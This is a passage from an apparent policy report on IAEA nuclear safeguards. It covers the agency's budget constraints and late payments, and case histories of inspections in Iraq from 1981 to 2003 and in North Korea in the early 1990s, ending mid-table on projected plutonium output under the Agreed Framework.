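Few sites are close to the average. A store with a little uranium needs far less inspection, while INFCIRC/153 would allow up to about 2,680 inspector-days a year at a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium. Inspecting one such plant up to that limit would take nearly a fifth of the days that inspectors spend in the field worldwide.

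The agency's workload is growing. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities continued to rise. The agency submitted about 11 per cent more samples for analysis in 2022 and 2023 than in the two years before. Finland and Sweden are preparing to bury used fuel deep underground, where inspectors cannot easily check it again. Japan is building a large plant to make plutonium fuel.

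Automation saves some labour. Software that picks out relevant camera images was in use at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025, and many instruments send their data to Vienna or a regional office, so nobody has to travel to collect it. But the equipment is a growing expense. The safeguards department has about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other registered items, which cost more than €259 million, and it expects that from the late 2020s replacement costs will exceed past levels of funding.

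### Who pays, and why the budget hardly grows

The General Conference sets each member's share of the regular budget, guided by the principles the UN uses for its own dues, so richer countries pay much more. The United States and China together pay 45 per cent, according to The Korea Times, or nearly €200 million of the €439 million that members owe for 2026.

The budget needs a two-thirds majority in both the Board of Governors and the General Conference. If all 35 governors vote, 12 can block it. Many developing countries want more money for medicine, farming and nuclear power, while the largest contributors want to hold down the total.

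Carlson and Tilemann trace the long-standing limits on the IAEA's budget to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors that began in the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began pressing for "zero real growth" throughout the UN system, meaning that budgets should rise only with prices. This later became the stricter "zero nominal growth", under which budgets stay fixed and inflation reduces what they can buy.

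The IAEA's budget for 2025 rose by 2.2 per cent to keep up with prices, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024). For 2026 and 2027, the Secretariat estimated that it needed 3.8 per cent more each year just to maintain its current level of work, but the members agreed to no increase. This removed €51 million from the proposed budget over the two years. By the same estimate, the verification budget will buy about €12 million less in 2027 than it did in 2025, a loss larger than the regular budget for safeguards in Iran.

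Staff costs make up 74 per cent of the agency's operating budget, so savings tend to mean fewer posts. Across all its departments, the agency cut the equivalent of about 30 full-time posts in 2022 and 2023, and planned a net cut of another 18 in 2024 and 2025. Most of the recent cuts were in administration.

The European Union called repeated budget freezes unsustainable (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, 2026) but said it would support the 2027 draft budget for the sake of consensus. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, also objected to the freeze, but it wants the budget to give equal weight to promoting nuclear technology, safety and safeguards. Verification already takes 39 per cent of the operating budget, so a larger safeguards budget would probably have to come with more money for development work, which would raise the cost of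 any agreement for the countries that pay most.

Donors fill part of the gap. In 2025 voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's €708.2 million revenue for all its work. The Group of 77 warned that relying on such money could harm the agency's independence. Donors can choose what to support and stop when their priorities change. The plan to fund two-thirds of the monitoring of Iran's promises through voluntary contributions left a politically sensitive task dependent on the goodwill of a few governments.

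### When the dues arrive late

The IAEA depends on members to pay their share of the budget, and in 2023 late payments caused its worst cash shortage up to then. Members paid more promptly in 2024, but by November 2025 overdue contributions had reportedly reached roughly €135 million, close to a third of what members owe in a year.

Payments were late again in 2026. In June Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid by then, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In September Carlson and Tilemann said the crisis was continuing. They blamed late payment by the United States and China, which they said "amount[s] to bullying behaviour" and could influence the agency's priorities. They did not show that either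 government had won a specific concession this way.

UN members also pay late, and on a larger scale. IISD reported that they owed the UN $1.586 billion at the start of December 2025, so late payment to the IAEA does not necessarily reflect a state's view of the agency's inspections.

The main penalty for not paying is loss of the right to vote, which applies only once a member's arrears equal its dues for the previous two years. For this reason, one Board member could not vote in September 2026 on reporting Iran to the Security Council. But if the United States and China both paid a year late, the agency would be short of nearly €200 million, more than its whole regular verification budget, and neither country would lose its vote.

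The Secretariat has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one month of the regular budget, and the European Union supports the proposal. The reserve would be about €37 million, enough to cover a short delay but only about a quarter of the amount overdue in November 2025.

### Would more money have prevented the failures?

A shortage of money affects how much the agency inspects. When it revised its method for planning inspections country by country, one requirement was that the work fit within existing resources. The agency also gives inspections that an agreement requires priority over the tools and methods that make them more effective. Those tools and methods are easier to postpone when cash is short, although they include much of the research that might help analysts find a hidden plant. All the voluntary money the agency sought for information analysis in 2026 was for developing methods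 and for support tasks of this kind.

More staff might have revealed some breaches sooner. Egypt's undeclared work appeared in published papers, so more analysts reading the scientific literature could have noticed it earlier. The Syrian reactor stood above ground for years, and a larger satellite-imagery team would have had a better chance of spotting it before Israel bombed it in 2007, though analysts would still have had to recognise what they were looking at. More frequent visits, or more instruments that report continuously, could also reduce the risk that a state turns declared plutonium into bomb parts between inspections.

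Money helps less with measurement. At a large reprocessing plant, extra inspectors would get much the same uncertain plutonium balance as the operator. Even with much better instruments, the annual balance could fail to show that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing.

Money helps least when a state refuses entry. The agency had enough inspectors when North Korea and Syria turned them away. The IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026, although Iran had the largest budget line of any single country. Satellite images can replace a little of the lost information, but they cannot show how much uranium is in a sealed tunnel.

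The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council for 15 months, and made no finding against South Korea or Egypt, because governments chose to put off or avoid those votes, not because of staffing.

Where governments have agreed on wider access, the extra cost has been modest. Monitoring Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal was planned to cost €7 million a year, about 4 per cent of the regular verification budget. The special teams that searched Iraq after 1991 had far more resources for one country than ordinary inspectors do, but the Security Council had also ordered Iraq to let them in.

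Doubling all the agency's work on individual countries would cost about €69 million a year, a small sum for the governments that pay most of the bill, so their refusal to pay more is also partly a lack of political will. But under the present rules, most of the extra money would go to counting declared material in countries that already cooperate. Spending it on analysts, imagery and sampling, especially in countries without an Additional Protocol, would do more to uncover hidden nuclear work.

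## Iraq: a programme missed, dismantled and then wrongly suspected

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the material Iraq declared and missed a large weapons programme. From 1991 to 1998, with special powers from the Security Council, they found that programme and dismantled it. In March 2003 they reported, correctly, that they had found no sign of its revival. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

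### Osirak and the turn to secrecy

Iraq's nuclear work centred on Tuwaitha, a research site near Baghdad where the Soviet Union had supplied a small reactor. In the 1970s Iraq bought two more research reactors from France, in a complex known as Osirak, along with laboratory equipment for reprocessing. The reactors were under safeguards. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), dates Saddam Hussein's order to explore a weapons option to 1979, the year he became president.

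Israel first tried to stop Iraq's Osirak reactor by sabotage. In 1979 its agents attacked the plant in southern France that had made the reactor's cores, and they destroyed an Italian supplier's offices in Rome. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor.

Scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down. Braut-Hegghammer holds that it prompted the weapons programme. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that Iraq meant Osirak to give its engineers experience, in case the country later acquired a larger reactor outside safeguards, and not to make plutonium for bombs.

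Pauly's account supports only part of this. After the raid, Iraqi scientists drew up concrete plans for a weapon, and in January 1982 the government reorganised its atomic energy commission around them. But Saddam's 1979 order came before the raid, so the raid did not create his interest in a bomb. He also told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, which ruled out plutonium and large-scale centrifuge enrichment. The raid probably made Iraq try harder with worse methods, and nobody can say whether that hastened or delayed an Iraqi bomb.

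The bombing of Osirak did make the inspectors' task harder. They could have monitored that reactor, which Iraq had declared, but the work that followed took place in undeclared facilities.

### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq's main route to bomb material became electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. Operators give uranium atoms an electric charge and shoot them through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly than the heavier uranium-238 atoms, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. The method is slow and uses a lot of electricity, but it needs no centrifuges. Iraqi scientists first separated isotopes this way in January 1986. The government then built EMIS plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, worked on centrifuges at Rashdiya and Furat, and set up a site at Al Atheer to develop and produce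 the weapon.

Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, which inspectors visited regularly. The site had its own EMIS equipment and, from 1987, a team called Group 4 whose job was to build the bomb. Chemists in the site's shielded laboratories also separated about 5 grams of plutonium in three runs without reporting it.

The inspectors had come to check Iraq's declared material, mainly reactor fuel, and it was all there. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, the IAEA therefore affirmed that Iraq had not diverted this material, and many governments took this to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became Director General, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

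The IAEA missed the programme partly because INFCIRC/153 gave inspectors only a narrow right of access, and partly because they lacked information. An account in the IAEA's own bulletin of the first post-war inspections described years of press speculation about secret work but "no hard information". Intelligence services did little better. Pauly writes that Israel first heard of the enrichment programme in 1989, and that the programme's size surprised the United States after the war.

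Inspectors with a right to walk around Tuwaitha might have noticed the magnets. Nobody would have sent them to Tarmiya, because nobody outside Iraq knew what was there. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection under its existing agreement, but it had no evidence pointing to a particular place. The Additional Protocol was the IAEA's main legal response to the failure.

In July 1991 the Board of Governors found Iraq in noncompliance, largely over material that Iraq had never declared. Carlson cites this as evidence that "diversion" covers hidden material as well as material missing from a declared store. If the term covered only declared material, a state could escape the charge by declaring nothing.

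### How close Iraq came

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months. Iraq's enrichment plants were not ready, so it planned to use highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimated that this would have yielded one or two weapons, no sooner than 1991. The Gulf War, which began in January 1991, ended the attempt.

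Safeguards were well suited to detecting this kind of diversion. But Iraq was already under a trade embargo and facing a large foreign army, so the risk of detection is unlikely to have deterred its leaders.

The longer-term programme was more dangerous. The Washington Institute thought it would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Pauly reports that two historians of the programme, Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, think Iraq would likely have acquired nuclear weapons during the 1990s.

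Judged by material alone, Iraq was far from a bomb. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, records no sign that Iraq ever made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Five grams of plutonium is 1/1,600 of a significant quantity. But Iraq had a working enrichment method, plants under construction and engineers who had spent years on the problem, none of which material accountancy measures.

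### What the Security Council added in 1991

The Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991. The resolution gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Resolution 707, in August, demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access, in the words of a later IAEA conference quoted by the Acronym Institute. Resolution 715, in October, approved a plan for long-term monitoring of Iraq.

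Together they gave the IAEA powers in Iraq that it has in no ordinary case:

| | Ordinary comprehensive agreement | Iraq under the 1991 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Mostly agreed points at declared sites | Any site, without notice |
| What the state may keep | Any peaceful nuclear plant, including enrichment | No enrichment or reprocessing; radioactive isotopes for uses such as medicine |
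| What happens to weapons-related equipment | The agency cannot take or destroy it | Inspectors destroy it, remove it or make it harmless |
| What the state must report | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also related industry, imports and exports |

The Council divided the work between two bodies. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had more authority, because only it could authorise inspections at sites Iraq had not declared.

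### Finding the programme and destroying it

Iraq's first declaration, on 27 April 1991, listed only the nuclear material that inspectors already knew about. It left out every enrichment plant and the weapons site at Al Atheer. Before the first inspection team arrived in May, Iraqi crews had begun burying the EMIS equipment, digging it up again and driving it from site to site.

A second team tracked the equipment to military camps, where guards refused to let it in. While inspectors waited at the front gate of one camp, a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq then submitted a fuller declaration on 7 July, which admitted to the enrichment work but still described Al Atheer as a centre for producing materials.

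In September 1991 a team led by David Kay and his deputy, Robert Gallucci, followed an American intelligence tip to a store of documents in Baghdad. On 23 September Iraqi officials seized most of the papers and kept them for about six hours. They later said they had used the time to remove everything on Group 4's weapons work. The inspectors then refused to leave without the documents, so soldiers and officials held them in a car park for days. Kay and Gallucci feared that some of their colleagues would fight back if beaten, so they asked the Iraqis to beat only the two of them, if anyone.

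Ekéus kept the Security Council informed from New York. The Council issued an ultimatum, and Iraq let the team go with its evidence. The papers the IAEA kept proved that Al Atheer's real purpose was nuclear weapons. Iraq admitted this on 21 October, and the agency later had the site's buildings destroyed.

By November 1992 the IAEA had completed most of the destruction. FAS lists more than 50,000 square metres of floor space blown up, and over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys destroyed or made harmless. The agency also removed all known weapon-usable material from Iraq. It shipped the unused and lightly used reactor fuel in three consignments by June 1992 and the more radioactive fuel in two more by February 1994.

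The inspections took little staff time. In an account that the IAEA circulated in 1997, Iraq put the total at 5,057 inspector-days, excluding long-term monitoring. That is roughly 800 a year, or about 6 per cent of the days the agency's inspectors now spend in the field worldwide. The results depended much more on where inspectors could go and what they could destroy than on how many inspectors there were.

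### What Kamel's defection revealed

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq could not be sure what he would reveal, so it invited the IAEA to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for withholding information, and steered inspectors to a chicken farm he owned, where officials had just stacked boxes of documents. In talks from 17 to 20 August, Iraqi officials described the 1990 crash plan to the agency.

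More than a year before Kamel defected, inspectors had removed the fuel that the crash plan depended on. His defection therefore did not uncover a working route to a bomb, though inspectors learned much from it about the programme's history and it led Iraq to hand over some remaining equipment. Dick Cheney, later the American vice-president, took the episode as proof that defectors reveal more than inspectors do. He was partly right, since the agency had worked in Iraq for four years with a right to go anywhere and had not learned of the crash plan.

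The more damaging effect was on trust. Pauly, drawing on a later CIA review and recordings of Saddam's meetings, argues that Iraq was now largely telling the truth, while Western governments took the new admissions as proof of how well it could hide things. They had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq maintained that it had abandoned the programme in April 1991 yet had hidden documents and equipment until at least August 1995.

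### Why Iraq gave way, and why it stopped

The inspectors were unarmed, and Iraq obstructed them whenever it thought it could. It gave way because it had lost a war and the ceasefire depended on disarmament, so a serious breach could restart the fighting. The Washington Institute notes that after the war a "material breach" was understood to permit military action by individual governments.

The Council also tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war, and the embargo caused great suffering among ordinary Iraqis. In late 1993 the government accepted the long-term monitoring it had resisted for two years, hoping the sanctions would end at once.

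The sanctions did not end, and Pauly thinks this is the main reason cooperation broke down. He calls the difficulty of making a believable promise of relief the "assurance dilemma". In August 1991 Saddam was already complaining to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received nothing, "not even a piece of bread". France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

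Pauly's evidence is unusually good, because American forces captured the recordings in 2003 and the speakers had not expected outsiders to hear them. Saddam may still have been performing for his subordinates, however. The explanation also fits the later years better than 1991, when Iraq was lying to inspectors before anyone could have broken a promise to it.

By October 1997 the IAEA had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the old programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapon-usable material. But it thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents, sample components and perhaps some unenriched uranium. In 1998 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, objected that many questions about weapon design and centrifuges remained open. The agency replied in effect that further investigation of the past was yielding little and that its staff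 were better used watching for a revival.

Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. It also publicised allegations that governments were using UNSCOM for spying. The inspectors withdrew in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them resume work under the Security Council's resolutions for nearly four years. The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, in 1999. The IAEA kept studying satellite images but said these were no substitute for inspections on the ground.

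### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, restored inspectors' right to go anywhere and let them interview Iraqis in private or abroad. Inspections resumed on 27 November as American forces gathered in the region. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) covers the period up to 17 March. In those sixteen weeks, teams averaging 14 people carried out 237 inspections, mostly without notice, at 148 locations, 27 of them new. They drove a radiation-detecting vehicle about 8,000 kilometres. Iraq admitted them everywhere they asked to go, including presidential compounds and private homes.

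The agency had more difficulty getting access to people than to buildings. Of the 17 Iraqis it interviewed under its new powers, only two agreed to speak alone and without a tape recorder.

American and British officials had cited several signs of a revived programme, and the agency examined them one by one.

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres wide. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Inspectors collected design papers, purchase records and committee minutes, and brought in centrifuge specialists. The inspectors found that Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, then changed them each time the project ran into trouble. This history explained the tubes' exact dimensions even if they were not meant for centrifuges. The specialists added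 that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment.

Iraq had also bought powerful magnets, which some centrifuges need. Inspectors examined twelve designs and found them in items such as missile guidance systems and electricity meters. None of the twelve would have worked directly in a centrifuge bearing.

Several governments gave the agency documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Its staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that the documents were forged.

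ElBaradei presented these results to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. After three months, he said, inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". They had visited the buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998 and found no nuclear work in them. He had told the Council in January that a few more months would be a "valuable investment in peace", UN News (2003) reported. The agency later estimated that it needed another two to three months, if Iraq kept cooperating.

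It never got that time. On 17 March the IAEA withdrew its staff after a warning of imminent military action.

### A correct answer that changed nothing

The United States then sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. Its final report of 2004 concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. The group found no concerted effort to revive the programme. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and it described centrifuge parts and documents that the head of the old centrifuge programme had kept buried at his home. So the IAEA was right that the programme had ended, and its earlier caution about hidden components was justified.

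The agency did better in 2003 than the intelligence services because it could test claims on site and did not have to trust a single source. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997 and later UNMOVIC, thought that after 1998 national intelligence was the least useful information inspectors had. Much of it came from defectors who knew little about current work and told agencies what they seemed to want to hear. Intelligence had been valuable in 1991, when inspectors knew almost nothing and a tip led them to the documents in Baghdad.

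The inspectors' findings bore directly on the official case for war, because the argument put to the UN was almost wholly about weapons of mass destruction (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). On 8 March the Washington Post reported that ElBaradei had contradicted claims by President Bush himself (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). The United States and Britain had sought a further resolution to authorise force, but they abandoned it for lack of support and invaded anyway, citing earlier resolutions.

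Whether a few more months of inspections would have made a difference depends on why the United States went to war, which scholars still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. The first holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the second that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the first school is right, a fuller report might have reduced the fear, although officials who remembered 1991 had some reason to doubt a clean result. If the second is right, nothing inspectors found would have mattered much. In either case, the IAEA had no power to delay the war, because it reports to the Security Council, which could not restrain two of its own permanent members.

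The threat of invasion had also helped the inspections succeed. ElBaradei told the Council that Iraq's cooperation had improved in the previous three weeks, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure". Inspectors might have seen less without the troops, but the governments that had sent the troops invaded before the inspections were finished.

### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002 and faced an invasion partly because others believed it did. Its failure to show the truth seems irrational, and some observers have suggested that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues instead, in *Cheater's Dilemma*, that a state that has cheated and then disarmed stays under sanctions whether or not it confesses, because nobody believes its denials and new admissions prove that it lied before. In a lecture under the same title, Braut-Hegghammer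 (2023) argued that the stakes had risen by 2002, because fresh admissions would have strengthened the case for war.

She found that the second obstacle was inside the regime. Even as war approached, Iraq's leaders had much more trouble getting subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. Officials who had spent years hiding things under a violent ruler did not readily believe an order to be open. Pauly accepts this but thinks it blames Iraqi disorder too much, since the United States had made confession pointless. He also finds no new evidence in the captured records for the theory that Iraq was bluffing.

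The two accounts are compatible, and both concern Iraq's willingness to tell the truth. A separate problem was that Iraq could not easily prove it. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons items, together with the records that could have shown this, so when it later said the items no longer existed, it had little evidence beyond its word. Its December 2002 declaration was consistent with what the IAEA knew about the nuclear programme but answered none of the questions left from 1998.

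Some questions remained open even where records were good. In 1998, Iraq had 228 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive that can be used in a nuclear weapon, under IAEA seal. When inspectors returned, they resealed about 196 tonnes. Iraq said it had moved the other 32 tonnes for civilian use, and the paperwork and soil samples were consistent with this. But the IAEA pointed out that no technical method can confirm how much of an explosive has already been detonated.

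The agency therefore sought credible assurance, rather than proof, that Iraq had nothing. It meant to reach that point within a few months and then keep cameras, air samplers and unannounced inspections in place indefinitely, so that any attempt to restart the programme would run a high risk of discovery. This plan required governments to accept some uncertainty about the past, which the United States and Britain refused to do in March 2003.

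## North Korea: a breach caught early and a bomb built anyway

Inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme for years, but in North Korea they found signs of a false declaration about two months after their first inspection. The Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council within a year. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has since built dozens.

### Less than 100 grams

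North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not supply power reactors otherwise. Its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history.

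The delay mattered because North Korea had been running a reactor since 1986 at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. North Korean engineers had built it to much the same design as British reactors of the 1950s. It produces only 5 megawatts of electricity, but it suits weapons work and can make about 6 kg of plutonium in a good year. If North Korea had met the deadline, inspectors could have counted the fuel rods from 1987 onwards.

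In May 1992 North Korea declared this reactor, two larger ones under construction, and a reprocessing plant 180 metres long and six storeys high, which it called a "Radiochemical Laboratory". It said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The physicist David Albright put the declared yield at about 90 grams in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), while the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis gives 62 grams in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*. Either amount is about 1 per cent of a significant quantity (8 kg).

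The government was welcoming at first. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that its foreign minister told American visitors the agency could "see anything it likes".

### How the samples contradicted the declaration

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. They also took samples of the declared plutonium and the liquid waste. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then ran several comparisons.

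One of them dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, 9 per cent after two and nearly 14 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the residue would have been the same age. According to Albright, the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

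Another comparison tested whether the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing is a chemical step, so it cannot change the proportions of the two. Most of the plutonium in a batch of fuel ends up in the product and a trace ends up in the waste, but both have the same share of plutonium-240. In the North Korean samples, the shares differed, so some of the waste must have come from different fuel than the declared plutonium.

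Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There should be other plutonium somewhere that matches the waste, and other waste that matches the plutonium. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

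These methods could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because a drop of waste from making a kilogram has the same isotope ratios as a drop from making a gram. Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have secretly unloaded fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

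American intelligence knew that the larger reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that this was long enough to remove at least half of the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. From the isotopes in the samples, he calculated that each tonne held 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. The fuel therefore contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, which was roughly 80 to 150 times the declared amount and enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

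North Korea rejected this. In a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea blamed a calculation error by the IAEA and said its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. Albright reported that some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

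The IAEA had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but nobody has shown whether the country was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States thousands of pages of reactor records, and Lewis writes that Albright found them consistent with the North Korean account and very hard to forge. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented in 1993 from the estimate of one or two bombs. But Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* says that American intelligence claimed in late 2001 and late 2002 that North Korea already had one or two weapons, then went back in January 2003 to saying that it probably had enough plutonium for them.

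### Two places to look

The agency wanted to see where North Korea kept the waste from separating plutonium, because it could have settled the matter. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Two IAEA officials had visited a building near the reprocessing plant in September 1992 and seen one storey with military equipment inside. The United States later supplied satellite photographs, taken during construction, that showed a lower storey. Workers had since hidden it by piling earth around it. Albright adds that trenches had run between the building and the plant, as if for pipes. A second site at Yongbyon had the layout of an outdoor waste store, much like one inspectors knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq. Workers had covered it with soil and planted trees and shrubs on top.

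North Korea answered that both sites were military and that the agency had no right to use another country's intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not ignore photographs showing where the answer might be. It offered arrangements to protect military secrets.

After months of informal requests, Blix asked on 9 February 1993 for a special inspection of both sites, the first that the IAEA had ever sought at an undeclared location. The next steps took less than two months, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993):

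- On 25 February the Board, having seen the photographs in closed session, called access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.
- On 10 March North Korea put off the inspectors' visit, citing an American and South Korean military exercise.
- On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.
- On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council.

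The Board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material. It therefore relied on both the legal test in the IAEA's Statute and the one in the safeguards agreement.

The refusal does not show how much plutonium North Korea had. A government hiding several kilograms would have kept inspectors out, but so would one that had very little and wanted its enemies to think it had more.

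On 11 May 1993 the Security Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter or set a penalty. In January 1992 the Council's members had promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of a violation. Fischer thought their reluctance to keep that promise was perhaps more serious than the agency's own difficulties.

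### The reactor core as evidence

The United States opened direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea then claimed what a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994) called a "unique NPT status", under which it would admit inspectors only to confirm that nothing had changed since February 1993.

In spring 1994 North Korea shut down the reactor to change the fuel, which gave the agency another way to learn about the reactor's past operation. The core held about 7,700 rods. Their irradiation would reflect eight years of operation if they had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, or five if North Korea had replaced them in 1989. Fuel near the centre of a core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge, so inspectors need to know where a rod came from to interpret its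 measurement. The agency asked to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions.

North Korea refused and began unloading the fuel without the safeguards the agency had requested. It had told the agency the job would take two months, but it used a second unloading machine, reportedly worked around the clock, and removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond afterwards, but they declined because by then nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it had lost the chance to select rods.

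Inspectors had watched part of the unloading and could still watch the pond, so this fuel was not missing. Albright estimated that it contained 17 to 33 kg of plutonium. But North Korea had destroyed evidence about earlier fuel.

On 10 June the Board suspended the agency's technical assistance to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. Three days later it left the IAEA, although it remained in the NPT and let inspectors stay at the pond. The United States proposed UN sanctions that would tighten in stages, but China and Japan were reluctant, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and came back with an offer to freeze the programme.

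### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would supply heavy fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 and a cost of about $4 billion. The United States also promised assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards normal relations.

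Under the Framework, North Korea did not have to let inspectors check its original declaration, the issue that had started the crisis, until a large part of the reactor project was complete. It had to do so before the key nuclear components arrived. The IAEA expected to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites and was unhappy about the delay. According to Lewis, the Clinton administration had decided that stopping further production was more urgent than finding out about the past.

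Inspectors lived at Yongbyon during the freeze. American technicians, including Robert Alvarez, helped secure about 8,000 spent fuel rods so the IAEA could keep them under surveillance (Alvarez 2020).

Estimates of how much plutonium the freeze prevented depend on the two unfinished reactors. Albright's 1994 projection gives these amounts for the years from 1995 to 2002:

| Reactor | Electrical output | Projected plutonium, 1995–2002 |
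|---|---|---|
| Running since 1986 | 5 megawatts | 40 kg |
| Under construction at Yongbyon | 50 megawatts | 200 kg |
| Under construction at Taechon | 200 megawatts | 360 kg |

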